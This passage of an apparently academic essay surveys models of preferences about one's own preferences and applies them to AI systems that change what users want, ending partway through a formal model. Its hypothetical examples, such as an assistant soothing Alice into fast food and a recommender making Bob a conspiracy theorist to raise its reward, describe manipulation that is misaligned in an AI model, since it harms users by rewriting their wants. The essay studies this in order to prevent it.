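# Meta-preferences over preference change and the regress problem

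## What a preference about one's own preferences is, and why AI influence makes it matter

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. A smoker who craves cigarettes and wishes the craving would go away has one, and so does a person who dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. Philosophers and economists have written about such preferences since the 1970s, mostly in connection with free will, self-control and welfare. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want them to, took up the idea more recently, because systems that recommend, advise and converse can change what people want. Several of these researchers propose that people's own preferences about change should determine which changes a system may bring about. But a meta-preference is itself a preference, so people can approve or disapprove of it in turn, and an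 AI system may be able to change it too.

### First-order preferences and the orders above them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use a broader definition that covers any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that makes a person like or dislike something, so habits and gut reactions qualify. This suits the study of recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products a user sees, because much of what people do on a feed is habit and gut reaction. The drawback of such breadth is that it can blur distinctions. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, acknowledge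 that researchers also use the word for beliefs, moods and personality traits, and they leave distinguishing these for later.

A first-order preference is about something other than one's own preferences, such as cigarettes, exercise or the evening news. A meta-preference, or second-order preference, is about another preference. A lazy person who would rather be less inclined to avoid work has one. So do people with racist or sexist instincts they wish they didn't have, an example from Franklin and colleagues. Franklin and colleagues also suggest that people want their moral views to be consistent, and they class this as a third-order preference because it bears on how conflicts among lower-order preferences should be resolved.

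Wanting not to smoke is different from wanting not to want to smoke. The former is a first-order preference, whatever the motive, because it is about cigarettes; someone could quit for the sake of their lungs and not mind the craving. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical study of recommender systems and authenticity, cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. With no incentive to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. This is good evidence that people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance, but it does not show whether they also wish they enjoyed their phones less.

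Behaviour in general is a poor guide to people's preferences about their own preferences. Brown takes up a point that the economist Amartya Sen made in the 1970s, that an observer who sees a smoker light up cannot tell a well-earned reward from a moment of shame. Similarly, a recommender system records the same twelve seconds of viewing whether the user enjoyed the video and wants more like it, thinks such videos are a waste of time, or stopped scrolling because a spouse was talking.

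### Guilty pleasures and the wish to change

Ashton and Franklin classify preferences by whether a person likes something and whether they like that fact about themselves. Someone who enjoys a film and is glad to enjoy it has a "righteous pleasure", while someone who enjoys it but wishes they didn't has a "guilty pleasure". Someone who can't stand something and approves of their own distaste has a "righteous hatred", while someone who dislikes exercise and thinks less of themselves for it has a "guilty hatred". Two viewers who watch the same film to the end with the same enjoyment can therefore belong in different categories, and a record of their viewing would not distinguish them.

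The table describes attitudes at a single moment. Ashton and Franklin add a separate category, conative preferences, for preferences about what one will prefer in future. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them more, because of a feeling of missing out on a whole cuisine. Ashton and Franklin stress that a guilty pleasure need not come with any such wish. A person can be embarrassed by their taste for celebrity gossip and still be content to have the same taste in ten years. A system that treated every sign of guilt as a request to change the preference would change people who had not asked to change.

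People can also be willing to give up a preference they don't disapprove of. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve imagines two gourmands who enjoy exactly the same dishes to the same degree. Only one of them would exchange the taste for fine food for a taste for music, given enough chances to hear music. Nothing in the example suggests that this gourmand is ashamed of liking food. So we can't infer whether people want to keep a taste from whether they approve or disapprove of it.

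### The result, the step and the cause

A person who has a view about a change in their preferences may be ranking the resulting preferences, the change itself, or its cause.

Voorhoeve's work is about the preferences a person ends up with. He calls a ranking of situations that holds the person's preferences fixed a "limited" preference, and a ranking of combinations of situation and preferences an "extended" one. For example, Paul, who has an artist's preferences, would rather be a struggling artist who cares about art than a rich banker who cares about banking, even though he would be satisfied as a banker. Rob, a banker, ranks the two lives in the opposite order. Voorhoeve argues that extended preferences are part of ordinary life. Being committed to ending world poverty partly means wanting to keep caring about it, and close friends take steps to maintain their affection. A person without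 such preferences would lack most of what people ordinarily call commitments.

A preference about a change in one's preferences differs from a preference about the end result, because the same result can be welcome from one starting point and unwelcome from another. A woman might think a life devoted to opera and a life devoted to folk music equally good, and still object to being converted from folk to opera now, after twenty years of playing the fiddle. A ranking of end results alone cannot represent her objection. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) acknowledge a similar gap in their mathematical model of people whose preferences change. The model can express a preference about AI influence only indirectly, and they suggest letting a person's evaluations apply to the transitions themselves.

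Franklin and colleagues use the term "preference-change preferences" for preferences about what causes a preference to change. They claim that a person can have exactly the preference they wanted and still have acquired it in an unacceptable way. They draw on the philosopher Ben Colburn, who holds that covert conditioning interferes with autonomy because people who are unaware of it cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. This test allows learning and deliberate work on one's own character but rules out manipulation and induced addiction. Ashton and Franklin define manipulation more broadly, focusing on whether it happens without the target's permission and reduces the target's autonomy. In their view, a person can be manipulated while knowing precisely how the manipulation works.

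These judgments can diverge. The mushroom-hater might be glad to end up liking mushrooms, and to make the change this year, but still refuse an app that caused it by pairing pictures of chanterelles with small rewards they wouldn't notice.

### How a system can gain by changing what people want

These problems would not arise if users' preferences never changed, and standard alignment methods roughly assume that they don't. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list static preferences among the premises of aligning a system to what one person finds rewarding, and observe that it is unclear what alignment means once that person's preferences change.

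Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant, for health reasons, to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. It is already unclear which request the assistant should honour. Now suppose developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned during training that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than continually urging her to eat vegetables. It therefore soothes her and supports the fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although the Alice who made the original request might have found the outcome horrifying.

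This can happen even if the assistant has no wish to manipulate anyone. A satisfaction score measures how well what a person gets matches what they want, so a system can raise the score by changing either one. Suppose Alice would rate each day of healthy nagging at 4 out of 10, each day of soothing at 2 while her worries last, and each day of untroubled fast food at 9. If ten days of soothing are enough to remove her worries, 30 days of nagging earn 120 points, while ten days of soothing followed by 20 days of untroubled fast food earn 200. Training that rewards the total will favour the soothing. The total doesn't account for the fact that the assistant helped change the preferences behind Alice's later ratings.

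Ashton and Franklin describe a related incentive in recommender systems, which they take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A program built to predict what users will click can do better by making the users more predictable. The support they cite comes from simulations. Evidence from real platforms shows influence, but often not on lasting preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changes to the news feed shifted the emotions expressed in users' posts. They also cite a randomised study from before the 2018 US elections, in which people who lost access to Facebook became less politically polarised and reported higher well-being. Political attitudes are closer to what a person cares about than a day's mood is, but neither study asked people whether they welcomed the change.

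### Letting people's own preferences decide

Kanwal and Tran consider it implausible to forbid AI systems to influence preferences at all, since any system that people use for long will affect what they notice and come to want. A ban would also remove much of the benefit of some systems because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, influence may be the main thing a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot has to offer.

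Ashton and Franklin propose instead that a system learn and respect its users' meta-preferences, including their preferences about the causes of change. For instance, it could ask for consent before making a recommendation likely to alter someone's tastes. Whether a change may go ahead depends on whether the person favours or rejects it. In a more recent version by Kanwal and Tran, a system pursues a person's well-being subject to limits on how far and how fast it may shift that person's preferences. They also call these limits meta-preferences, but the limits are the designers' own normative choices, as Kanwal and Tran openly say. The limit on speed would constrain even a user who wanted to change quickly.

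Engineers could work out which preference changes a system caused instead of asking people about them. Ashton and Franklin discuss several methods of this kind. Everitt and colleagues propose that a recommender serve the preferences the user would have had without encountering the system, which removes its incentive to change the user's actual preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2022) penalise preference shifts that differ from those the user would undergo if the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues trace the causal path that runs through the user's preferences and stop the algorithm from using that path to pursue its objective.

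Ashton and Franklin object that some users like the shift. A service might use the same songs to draw two listeners from folk to jazz. One had hoped for years to broaden their taste, while the other plays in a folk band and regrets the change. The causes are the same in both cases, so even an exact causal analysis cannot distinguish the welcome shift from the unwelcome one. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but causal analysis is still needed. Someone who accepts persuasion by argument but rejects covert conditioning has a preference about causes, and a system can respect it only if somebody knows which of the two is influencing that person.

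A rival approach would consult an idealised version of the person who is calm, fully informed and has time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that this choice of conditions already expresses a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, and for them the calm version is the wrong one to consult. Yet Franklin and colleagues also say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference, and they do not explain how to weigh one against the other.

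The proposal would also be stronger if meta-preferences stayed stable while other preferences changed. Ashton and Franklin believe that they are more stable, though not fixed. The sight of a fast-food restaurant can change what a person wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, whereas a chronic illness may change that wish too. But a wish to be healthy is about health, so it is strictly a first-order preference. The example shows that long-standing aims outlast passing appetites, but not that preferences about preferences do.

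Anyone who wants meta-preferences to govern AI influence therefore has three problems to face.

- The regress of levels arises because every preference about preferences is itself a preference, so a person can hold a further preference about that one, and so on up. Ashton and Franklin accept in a footnote that the levels can go arbitrarily high, and it is then unclear where a judgment about any change would be complete.

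- The regress of authority concerns why any one order, or any one moment in a person's life, should have the final say. Early Alice condemns the assistant's influence and late Alice endorses it, and an appeal to either of them takes for granted that hers is the view that counts.

- The regress of influence arises because the preferences by which a person judges an influence may be products of influence themselves. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first, and then change the rest with what would look like permission.

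## How decision theory and economics model preferences over preferences

A rule based on meta-preferences requires a way to represent them and check them against what people do. Decision theorists and economists have developed several models for this since the 1970s, but they disagree about whether a person with a meta-preference is ranking propositions, complete orderings of options, menus, worldviews or acts of choosing. Each kind of ranking would show up in different behaviour. Most of the models do not represent how a preference came about.

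### Jeffrey's smoker

In "Preference among Preferences" (1974), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey applied his general theory of decision to preferences themselves. He reprinted a revised version in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). In Jeffrey's theory, people rank propositions, meaning anything that can be true or false. "I smoke today" is a proposition, and so is "I prefer smoking to abstaining". People can therefore rank having one preference against having another, using the same relation they use for everything else. The economist Jun Hyun Ji, in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (2025), summarises Jeffrey's case of a heavy smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference.

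In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Suppose a smoker values a day of craving and smoking at 4, a day of craving and abstaining at 2, and a day of abstaining without craving at 10. He gives these days probabilities of 80, 18 and 2 per cent, and he never smokes without a craving. For him, "I smoke" is worth 4 and "I abstain" is worth only 2.8, because abstaining nearly always means a day of craving, so he prefers to smoke. But "I have the craving" is worth about 3.6 and "I don't have the craving" is worth 10, so he would rather be someone who prefers to abstain. Both rankings follow consistently from the same values and probabilities.

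The result depends on the smoker caring about the craving itself. Suppose instead that a day of smoking were worth 4 and a day of abstaining 2, with or without the craving. Since the craving makes smoking more likely, having it would be worth more than lacking it, and the smoker would be content with his preference. People who value a preference only for the actions it leads to, and who judge those actions by their present preferences, will tend to approve of their present preferences. To disapprove, they must also care about something else, such as the misery of the craving or what kind of person to be.

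We can't tell from seeing a smoker light up whether he wants to stop wanting cigarettes. His willingness to pay for a treatment that removed the craving would be better evidence, though he might pay only to protect his lungs. The clearest evidence would come from someone who has already quit for good and still pays to stop wanting cigarettes, because the treatment would not change whether he smokes.

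"I would prefer to prefer abstaining" is also a proposition, so preferences can be nested further. *Stanovich on CEV* quotes an example from the psychologist Keith Stanovich about a smoker called John. John prefers to smoke but wishes he preferred not to, and he has a third-order preference for that wish over his preference for smoking. Jeffrey's theory can represent John's preferences at every level, but it has no rule for which level should guide him.

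### Sen's rankings of rankings

In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen proposed ranking whole orderings, each of which lists options from best to worst. He used this ranking of orderings, called a meta-ranking, to describe morality. A moral code can identify the best ordering of actions and also rank others against one another, so people who fall short of the ideal can still do better or worse.

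Suppose Maya likes beef best, then fish, then lentils. She wishes she liked lentils best, then fish, then beef. She doubts that she will ever like lentils that much, but she would consider it a real improvement to like fish best, then lentils, then beef. Her meta-ranking puts the lentils-first ordering at the top, the fish-first ordering next and her actual tastes at the bottom. If we knew only her ideal, we could not tell whether she would welcome a change to the fish-first ordering.

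Ji shows how to derive a ranking like Maya's from numbers. Suppose her ideal values are 3 for lentils, 2 for fish and 1 for beef, and she is equally likely to face each of the three possible pairs of dishes. Each ordering's score is the sum of the ideal values of the dishes it would lead her to choose, one from each pair.

| Ordering, best to worst | Lentils or fish | Lentils or beef | Fish or beef | Total |
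|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lentils, fish, beef | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Fish, lentils, beef | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Beef, fish, lentils | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Under this method, the ordering that matches the ideal always ranks first, but Sen's proposal doesn't require that. Maya could believe that lentils are the best thing to eat and still not want to become someone who likes them best, perhaps because her family's shared meals matter to her. With this freedom, though, there can be too many orderings to rank. Three options have six strict orderings and ten have 3,628,800, so nobody could report a full meta-ranking of an ordinary week's groceries. Sen allowed meta-rankings to be incomplete, which makes them more realistic but leaves some preference changes unevaluated.

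Maya's choices at dinner don't reveal her meta-ranking, because she picks the beef every time. The philosopher Sören Halldén imagined a choice that would reveal which of two preferences a person values more. As Ji recounts it, a patient faces brain surgery that will destroy either her ability to tell water from petrol or her ability to tell orange juice from grape juice. She likes both juices better than water, yet she would keep the ability to tell water from petrol. Halldén concluded that the value of preferring x to y is the difference in value between x and y. If orange juice is worth 10 to her, grape juice 9, water 6 and petrol −50, preferring water to petrol is worth 56 and preferring orange to grape is worth 1. Ji objects that Halldén considers only preferences the patient already has and takes them to be ideal. She can use the rule to decide which preference to save, but it doesn't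 cover the smoker, who wants to lose one.

### Preferences between menus

Economists tend to trust choices more than statements. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, found a kind of choice that seems to reveal an unwelcome desire. They consider someone who first chooses a menu, meaning a set of options, and later chooses one option from it. In standard theory a larger menu is never worse, since the person can ignore the extra options. If someone pays to have an option removed, its mere availability must have a cost. Gul and Pesendorfer give a menu A the value

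U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u(x) is the value of option x when it is the only one available, and v(x) is how tempting it is. The person chooses the option with the highest sum of u and v. The cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the chosen one.

Suppose an evening with a novel has u = 5 and v = 0, and an evening with a video game has u = 1 and v = 3. With only the novel in the house, the evening is worth 5. With only the game, it is worth 1 + 3 − 3 = 1. With both, the reader chooses the novel because its u + v is 5 and the game's is 4, but the evening is worth only 5 − 3 = 2. She would therefore give up as much as 3 units of value to have the game out of the house. If the game's temptation, v, rises to 6, she plays it, and the evening is worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as if she had only the game. These cases obey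 the model's central axiom, set betweenness, under which the value of two menus combined is never higher than that of the better menu or lower than that of the worse one.

This ranking is over menus, though, and the tastes u and v stay fixed, so the model has no option of losing the temptation. A preference for the smaller menu also doesn't show that the reader disapproves of liking video games, because she may just find it tiring to resist them.

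It can even show the reverse. Ji shows that the same formula describes people who avoid guilt, with v now standing for how they think they ought to choose. Suppose a woman walking home can keep her money (u = 5, v = 0) or give it to a charity collector (u = 1, v = 3). A street without the collector is worth 5 to her and one with the collector is worth 2, so she crosses the road. Experimenters have observed people avoiding chances to be generous in this way. She has the same numbers as the reader, but the reader may wish she felt no pull towards the game, while this woman may be glad to feel a pull towards generosity. Choosing a smaller menu is evidence of inner conflict, but it does not show which side of the conflict the person endorses.

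In *Temptation and Revealed Preference* (2011), Jawwad Noor questioned Gul and Pesendorfer's assumption that people choose their menus in a cool moment, before temptation starts. He argued that a menu containing something tempting can itself be tempting. When the reader decides what to bring home for tonight, the prospect of the game may already add 4 to the value of the menu with both, making it worth 6, compared with 5 for the novel alone. An economist who saw her carry both home would wrongly conclude that she did not want commitment.

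Noor's remedy is to look at choices with more distant consequences. If the game's pull falls from 4 to 1 when she decides about next month, she will choose the novel alone, by 5 to 3, which reveals what she thinks she should do. This works only if the temptation fades with delay faster than her considered judgment does, which may be true of video games but is less obviously true of status or revenge. Moving the choice up a level, to menus of menus, does not remove the problem either. Ji cites a result by Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) that when people care about the act of choosing as well as the outcome, choices at any such level leave part of their welfare undetermined.

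### Choosing a worldview

None of these models describes someone who changes their own preferences over time. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, do describe such a person. They suppose that people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences, and that people can choose the worldview they will have next. In a simple version with two worldviews and two possible actions, a person chooses α′ to maximise

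(1−λ)U(α′, z(α′)) + λU(α, z(α′)).

The current worldview α is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the person gives to worldview 1, and the rest goes to worldview 2. The next worldview is α′, and z(α′) is the action the person will take once they hold it. U(α, x) is the value of action x according to worldview α. Both terms measure the value of the same future action, one by the standards the person will have then and the other by their present standards. The parameter λ is the weight on present standards, so a low λ means a flexible mindset.

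At λ = 0, people adopt whichever worldview will leave them most satisfied by that worldview's own standards, however much they would object to it today. At λ = 1, they judge the future entirely by their current standards. Even then, they care about their future worldview only because it affects what they will do, so they consider worldviews that lead to the same action equally good.

Bernheim and colleagues (2020) prove in their online appendix that, under certain conditions, there is a threshold α*. People whose current α is below it move completely to worldview 2, people above it move completely to worldview 1, and both groups then stay there. One condition is that people get more from each action if they hold the worldview that favours it. A mixture of worldviews is then never the best choice, because once a person knows which action they will take, moving fully to the matching worldview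 raises the first term of the formula and leaves the second unchanged.

Suppose Leah is torn between an ambitious worldview, which values long working hours at 8 and short hours at 2, and a relaxed one, which values long hours at 4 and short hours at 10. She gives ambition a weight of 0.6, so she currently values long hours at 6.4 and short hours at 5.2, and she works long hours. If λ, the weight she gives her present preferences, is 0.5, becoming fully relaxed scores half of 10 plus half of 5.2, or 7.6, while becoming fully ambitious scores half of 8 plus half of 6.4, or 7.2, so she becomes relaxed. If λ is 0.8, the scores are 6.16 and 6.72, and she becomes ambitious. The same starting preferences therefore lead to opposite outcomes depending on λ. The starting weight on ambition above which she becomes ambitious is 0.67 when λ is 0.5 and 0.54 when λ is 0.8. If λ is below 0.25, she becomes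 relaxed even if she starts out wholly ambitious.

Both extremes are self-endorsing when λ is high enough, meaning that a person who reaches one has no reason under the formula to leave it. The appendix extends this result to any number of worldviews. A worldview persists at high values of λ if people who hold it have a single favourite action, and that action satisfies people more under that worldview than under any other.

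The threshold disappears if one worldview is more satisfying whatever the person does. In the two-action case, everyone with λ below 1 then ends up with the happier worldview, although some approach it in steps. A person may first take on a milder version of the old worldview, which still leads to the old action, and switch to the happier one later. They can foresee this outcome but can't bind their later selves. In a variation, people can also choose how flexible they will be. To slow the drift, anyone who picks a next worldview that firmly favours the old action also makes themselves as inflexible as possible. Leah's λ expresses how she wants to weigh future standards against present ones, so choosing it amounts to having a preference one order higher.

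The appendix also covers outside influence. In the threshold case, a temporary ban on an action can permanently change a worldview if it lasts long enough. If Leah is wholly ambitious, with λ = 0.8, and discounts each period by 10 per cent, banning long hours for 18 periods is enough to make her turn relaxed at once and stay relaxed after the ban ends. A tax or subsidy strong enough to dictate her hours would do the same. In each case Leah chooses her new worldview and nobody deceives her. A test that checked only whether people had chosen their new preferences would therefore pass the change, even though somebody else had made her old preferences harder to keep.

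The theory is harder to test than to solve, because an observer can see Leah's hours but not her α or λ. The formula also omits one ordinary kind of meta-preference. Ambitious Leah might find it shameful to become a relaxed person, regardless of the hours she would work. In the formula, she uses her present worldview to judge only her future actions, so it can't represent that attitude. It also can't represent the reluctance of Voorhoeve's artist to become a banker.

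### Valuing the act of choosing

Ji asks what a choice is worth apart from its outcome. The model has two characters, who may be the same person: Bob chooses an option x from a menu A, and Amy judges what his choice reveals about his preferences. Her judgment has the value

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v is the ranking of options that Amy thinks Bob should have, and r(A) is a reference option in the menu against which she measures his choice. If Bob has only one option, it is its own reference and his choice scores zero, since he has willingly given up nothing.

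In one of Ji's examples, a parent values homework at 10, playing outside at 2 and television at 0. Bob, who can choose between homework and television, does homework 55 per cent of the time, which is worth 5.5 on average. Cindy, who can choose between playing outside and television, always plays outside. A parent who measures children against the best option they had gives Bob −4.5 and Cindy 0, while a parent who measures them against the worst option gives Bob 5.5 and Cindy 2. The two parents agree about what children should prefer but disagree about how to credit a choice that falls short, and a ranking of outcomes alone cannot capture that disagreement.

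The model also makes a prediction that distinguishes it from theories of temptation. Suppose someone is dividing money between himself and a stranger, and he expects to be selfish but would like to be fair. Choosing 5 each over 6 for himself and 4 for the stranger gives him one unit of pride on Ji's scale. A third option, which gives both of them slightly more than 6, is better for everyone, but choosing it takes no sacrifice and so brings no pride. If he values the pride enough, he will remove this third option from his own menu. Temptation models can explain why people avoid options they think are bad for them, but not why they would avoid the best one.

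Ji suggests three tests. Researchers could look for people who actually remove the better option, combine choices with reports of pride and guilt to estimate welfare, or have a recipient choose who will divide the money after seeing each candidate's past choices. The third design would make all the axioms directly testable. But the recipient cares only about getting more money, and wants a fair-minded divider because that person is likely to give more. The test would confirm that people rank other people's preferences by their results, which differs from the smoker's attitude to his own preferences.

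Ji's definition is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. To prefer a preference is to prefer behaving as if one had it. Ji distinguishes this from wanting a different state of mind, as when a killer who has decided not to kill still wants to be rid of the desire. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026), a more recent version, opens with a wife who is upset about undone dishes and tells her husband that he should want to do them. The revised model separates her preference about the outcome from her preference about what his choice reveals. A husband who hated doing the dishes but did them every night without showing it would still satisfy both preferences.

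### Second-order preferences as evidence about welfare

Some economists would use second-order preferences to decide what is good for people. Bernheim describes a framework, developed with Antonio Rangel, that defines welfare directly by choice. Roughly, x is better for a person than y if they choose x over y. The framework has trouble with someone who buys cigarettes in the morning and throws them away at night, because they don't consistently choose either option. Many behavioural economists would call one of the two choices a mistake.

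Ferreira, in *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?*, objects that inconsistency alone does not show a mistake. A person whose tastes have changed will choose differently from before, and may fully identify with the new tastes. Ferreira calls such preferences reflexive and proposes refining choice-based welfare rankings with data on whether people identify with their preferences or with a change in them. If a smoker buys cigarettes and later throws them away, but identifies only with throwing them away, the refined ranking would favor that choice. Ferreira sketches one model in which people judge their preferences in retrospect and another in which they look ahead, and allows for people who alternate between several preferences as well as people whose single preference evolves.

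Bruckner (2011), in *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality*, argues that second-order preferences matter only for actions that change or maintain first-order preferences, and that they do not trump the first-order ones. The smoker's wish to lose the craving would then count in favour of joining a programme to quit, but would not make tonight's cigarette any less good for him. The two positions differ less in practice than in principle, because tonight's cigarette also helps to maintain the craving. They still differ over a one-off pleasure that neither changes nor maintains a preference. Ferreira's data could count against it, while Bruckner would judge it by the first-order preference alone.

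The economist David George applied the idea to whole markets, most fully in *Preference Pollution* (2001), on how markets create desires that people dislike having. Suppose an advertising campaign gives a customer a craving that earns the seller £3, but the customer would have paid £5 never to have it. The seller does not have to buy permission to change the customer's tastes, so the £5 loss appears in nobody's accounts. Once the craving exists, a standard welfare analysis counts the purchase as a benefit, because the customer now wants the product. Choices made after the change cannot correct this error, so the evidence has to include what people think of having the craving.

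Whoever uses such evidence still has a decision to make. Ji describes a mother who knows that her son will play on his phone instead of cleaning his room, and will feel guilty if she has asked him to clean it. She can spare him the guilt by cleaning the room herself, or ask him anyway because she thinks the guilt will help him grow up. Knowing all of the boy's first- and second-order preferences does not settle which is better for him, because that also depends on what the mother wants him to want. Ji concludes that welfare analysis has to make the planner's own higher-order preferences explicit.

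### Which models can distinguish one way of changing from another

A smoker might lose her craving by June either because she takes a course she signed up for or because an app she uses for something else conditions her without her knowledge. Even if her preferences in June, and everything she does before and after, would be the same either way, many people would strongly prefer the course. A model suited to preferences over preference change has to be able to represent that.

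| Approach | What it ranks | Can it rank the course above the app? |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey | Propositions | Yes, if the propositions mention the cause |
| Sen | Orderings of options | No, both routes end in the same ordering |
| Gul and Pesendorfer; Noor | Menus | No, the person's underlying tastes never change |
| Bernheim and colleagues | Sequences of worldviews and actions | Only if the routes differ in timing or in what she does on the way |
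| Ji | Acts of choosing | No, her choices are the same |
| Ferreira | Preferences and changes that a person does or doesn't identify with | Yes, if her judgment takes the cause into account |

Jeffrey's theory is the most expressive because it treats "I lose the craving through hidden conditioning" as a proposition like any other. But it doesn't explain how actions change preferences from one month to the next, whereas the model from Bernheim and colleagues does. A preference about covert methods is also hard to reveal by choice. The smoker can't turn down the app's conditioning while it is happening, since it works only if she doesn't notice it. She can reveal her preference only beforehand, for instance by paying more for an app that rules out such methods.

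The two approaches are easy to combine formally, by subtracting from the worldview formula a penalty that depends on the method of change. It is harder to decide which worldview should set the penalty. By June, hidden conditioning could have made the smoker stop minding hidden conditioning, and a penalty set by α′ would then be zero.

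## Adding preferences about change to a model of an AI that influences people

In the model from Bernheim and colleagues, Leah chooses her own next worldview. An AI system that gives recommendations or advice is a second decision-maker, whose actions change what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues model this situation as a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP). A DR-MDP doesn't explicitly include preferences about change, but we can add them and calculate how well these meta-preferences would protect the person from unwanted influence.

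### States, cognitive states and rewards

An ordinary Markov decision process, or MDP, describes an agent that acts repeatedly in a world its actions affect. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and the reward function scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over H steps, where H is called the horizon.

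When developers train a system to serve someone, R represents what that person wants. An ordinary MDP has only one R, so using one means assuming that the person's wants stay the same whatever the system does.

A DR-MDP adds a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ is everything in a person that affects how they evaluate what happens, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′).

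The definition of a cognitive state is broad because existing methods for learning rewards can't isolate preferences. They infer what people want from ratings and choices, which also reflect hunger, false beliefs and mistakes. Carroll and colleagues use R_θ to mean whatever a state-of-the-art method would learn from a person in cognitive state θ. They find it strange to call a change of belief a change in the reward function, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate the two. A DR-MDP fitted to real data might therefore represent a person as acquiring new values when they had only learned a fact.

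Each reward function scores every possible step, including those that would occur while the person was in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent Alice's first request to her assistant, about what it should do once she no longer cared about eating well. A model that recorded only what Alice wanted at each moment would omit that request.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing at each step. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while inaction returns him to his original outlook. Original Bob scores each exposure at −100, and influenced Bob scores each at 100. Original Bob would want no such content even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and influenced Bob would want it even if he stopped being one. For simplicity, we can score inaction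 at 0 for both.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a baseline in which the system always does nothing. A policy influences a person if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than the baseline does. Bob would keep his original outlook if the system did nothing, so showing him the content before the last step counts as influence.

This definition covers both good and bad influence, whether deliberate or accidental. It includes a maths tutor's lessons, the side effects of a system that acts at random, and a system preventing a change the person would otherwise have gone through. Whether a system counts as influencing someone depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is hard to say for a news feed because a feed has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default and admit that this is somewhat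 arbitrary.

A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy gets the highest total reward under every reward function the person could come to have. Over 13 steps, always showing Bob the content totals −1,300 under his original reward function and 1,300 under his influenced one, while never showing it totals 0 under both. The case is ambiguous because the best policy is never to show the content under the original function and always to show it under the influenced one.

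Developers who want the system to act anyway have to choose an objective U(ξ) that scores a whole trajectory ξ of states, cognitive states and actions. Three of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare differ only in which of Bob's cognitive states they use to score the trajectory. The table gives each objective's total over 13 steps if Bob starts with his original outlook.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Constant exposure | Constant inaction |
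|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | 1,100 | 0 |
| Initial reward | Bob as he is at the start | −1,300 | 0 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 1,300 | 0 |

Recommender systems that maximise total engagement come closest to real-time reward, since a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Under this objective, original Bob scores the first exposure at −100 and influenced Bob scores each later one at 100, for a total of 100(H−2) over H steps. The system therefore scores higher by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever the horizon is at least three steps.

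Initial reward protects Bob here, but only because he starts with his original outlook. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him the content. Even if he happens to recover, the system will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

Initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that counts only his initial preferences will encourage him to become one. He then dislikes the life, scoring it at −10 a step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him.

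### A term for the change itself

In a DR-MDP, Bob's objection to becoming a conspiracy theorist appears only through his low scores for the content. Carroll and colleagues don't develop their suggestion of scoring the transitions themselves. A simple version, with notation and numbers invented here for illustration, replaces the score for each step with

R_θ(s, a, s′) + g_θ(θ′, θ″, m).

The new term, g, is the value that a person in cognitive state θ places on moving from θ′ to θ″ by means m. With g, the model can represent that Bob objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist but not to becoming a vegetarian, and that he accepts being changed by open argument but not by hidden conditioning.

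Suppose original Bob places a value of −M on the change that the content causes in him, and influenced Bob has no view about it. Under real-time reward, constant exposure over H steps is now worth

−100 − M + 100(H−1) = 100(H−2) − M.

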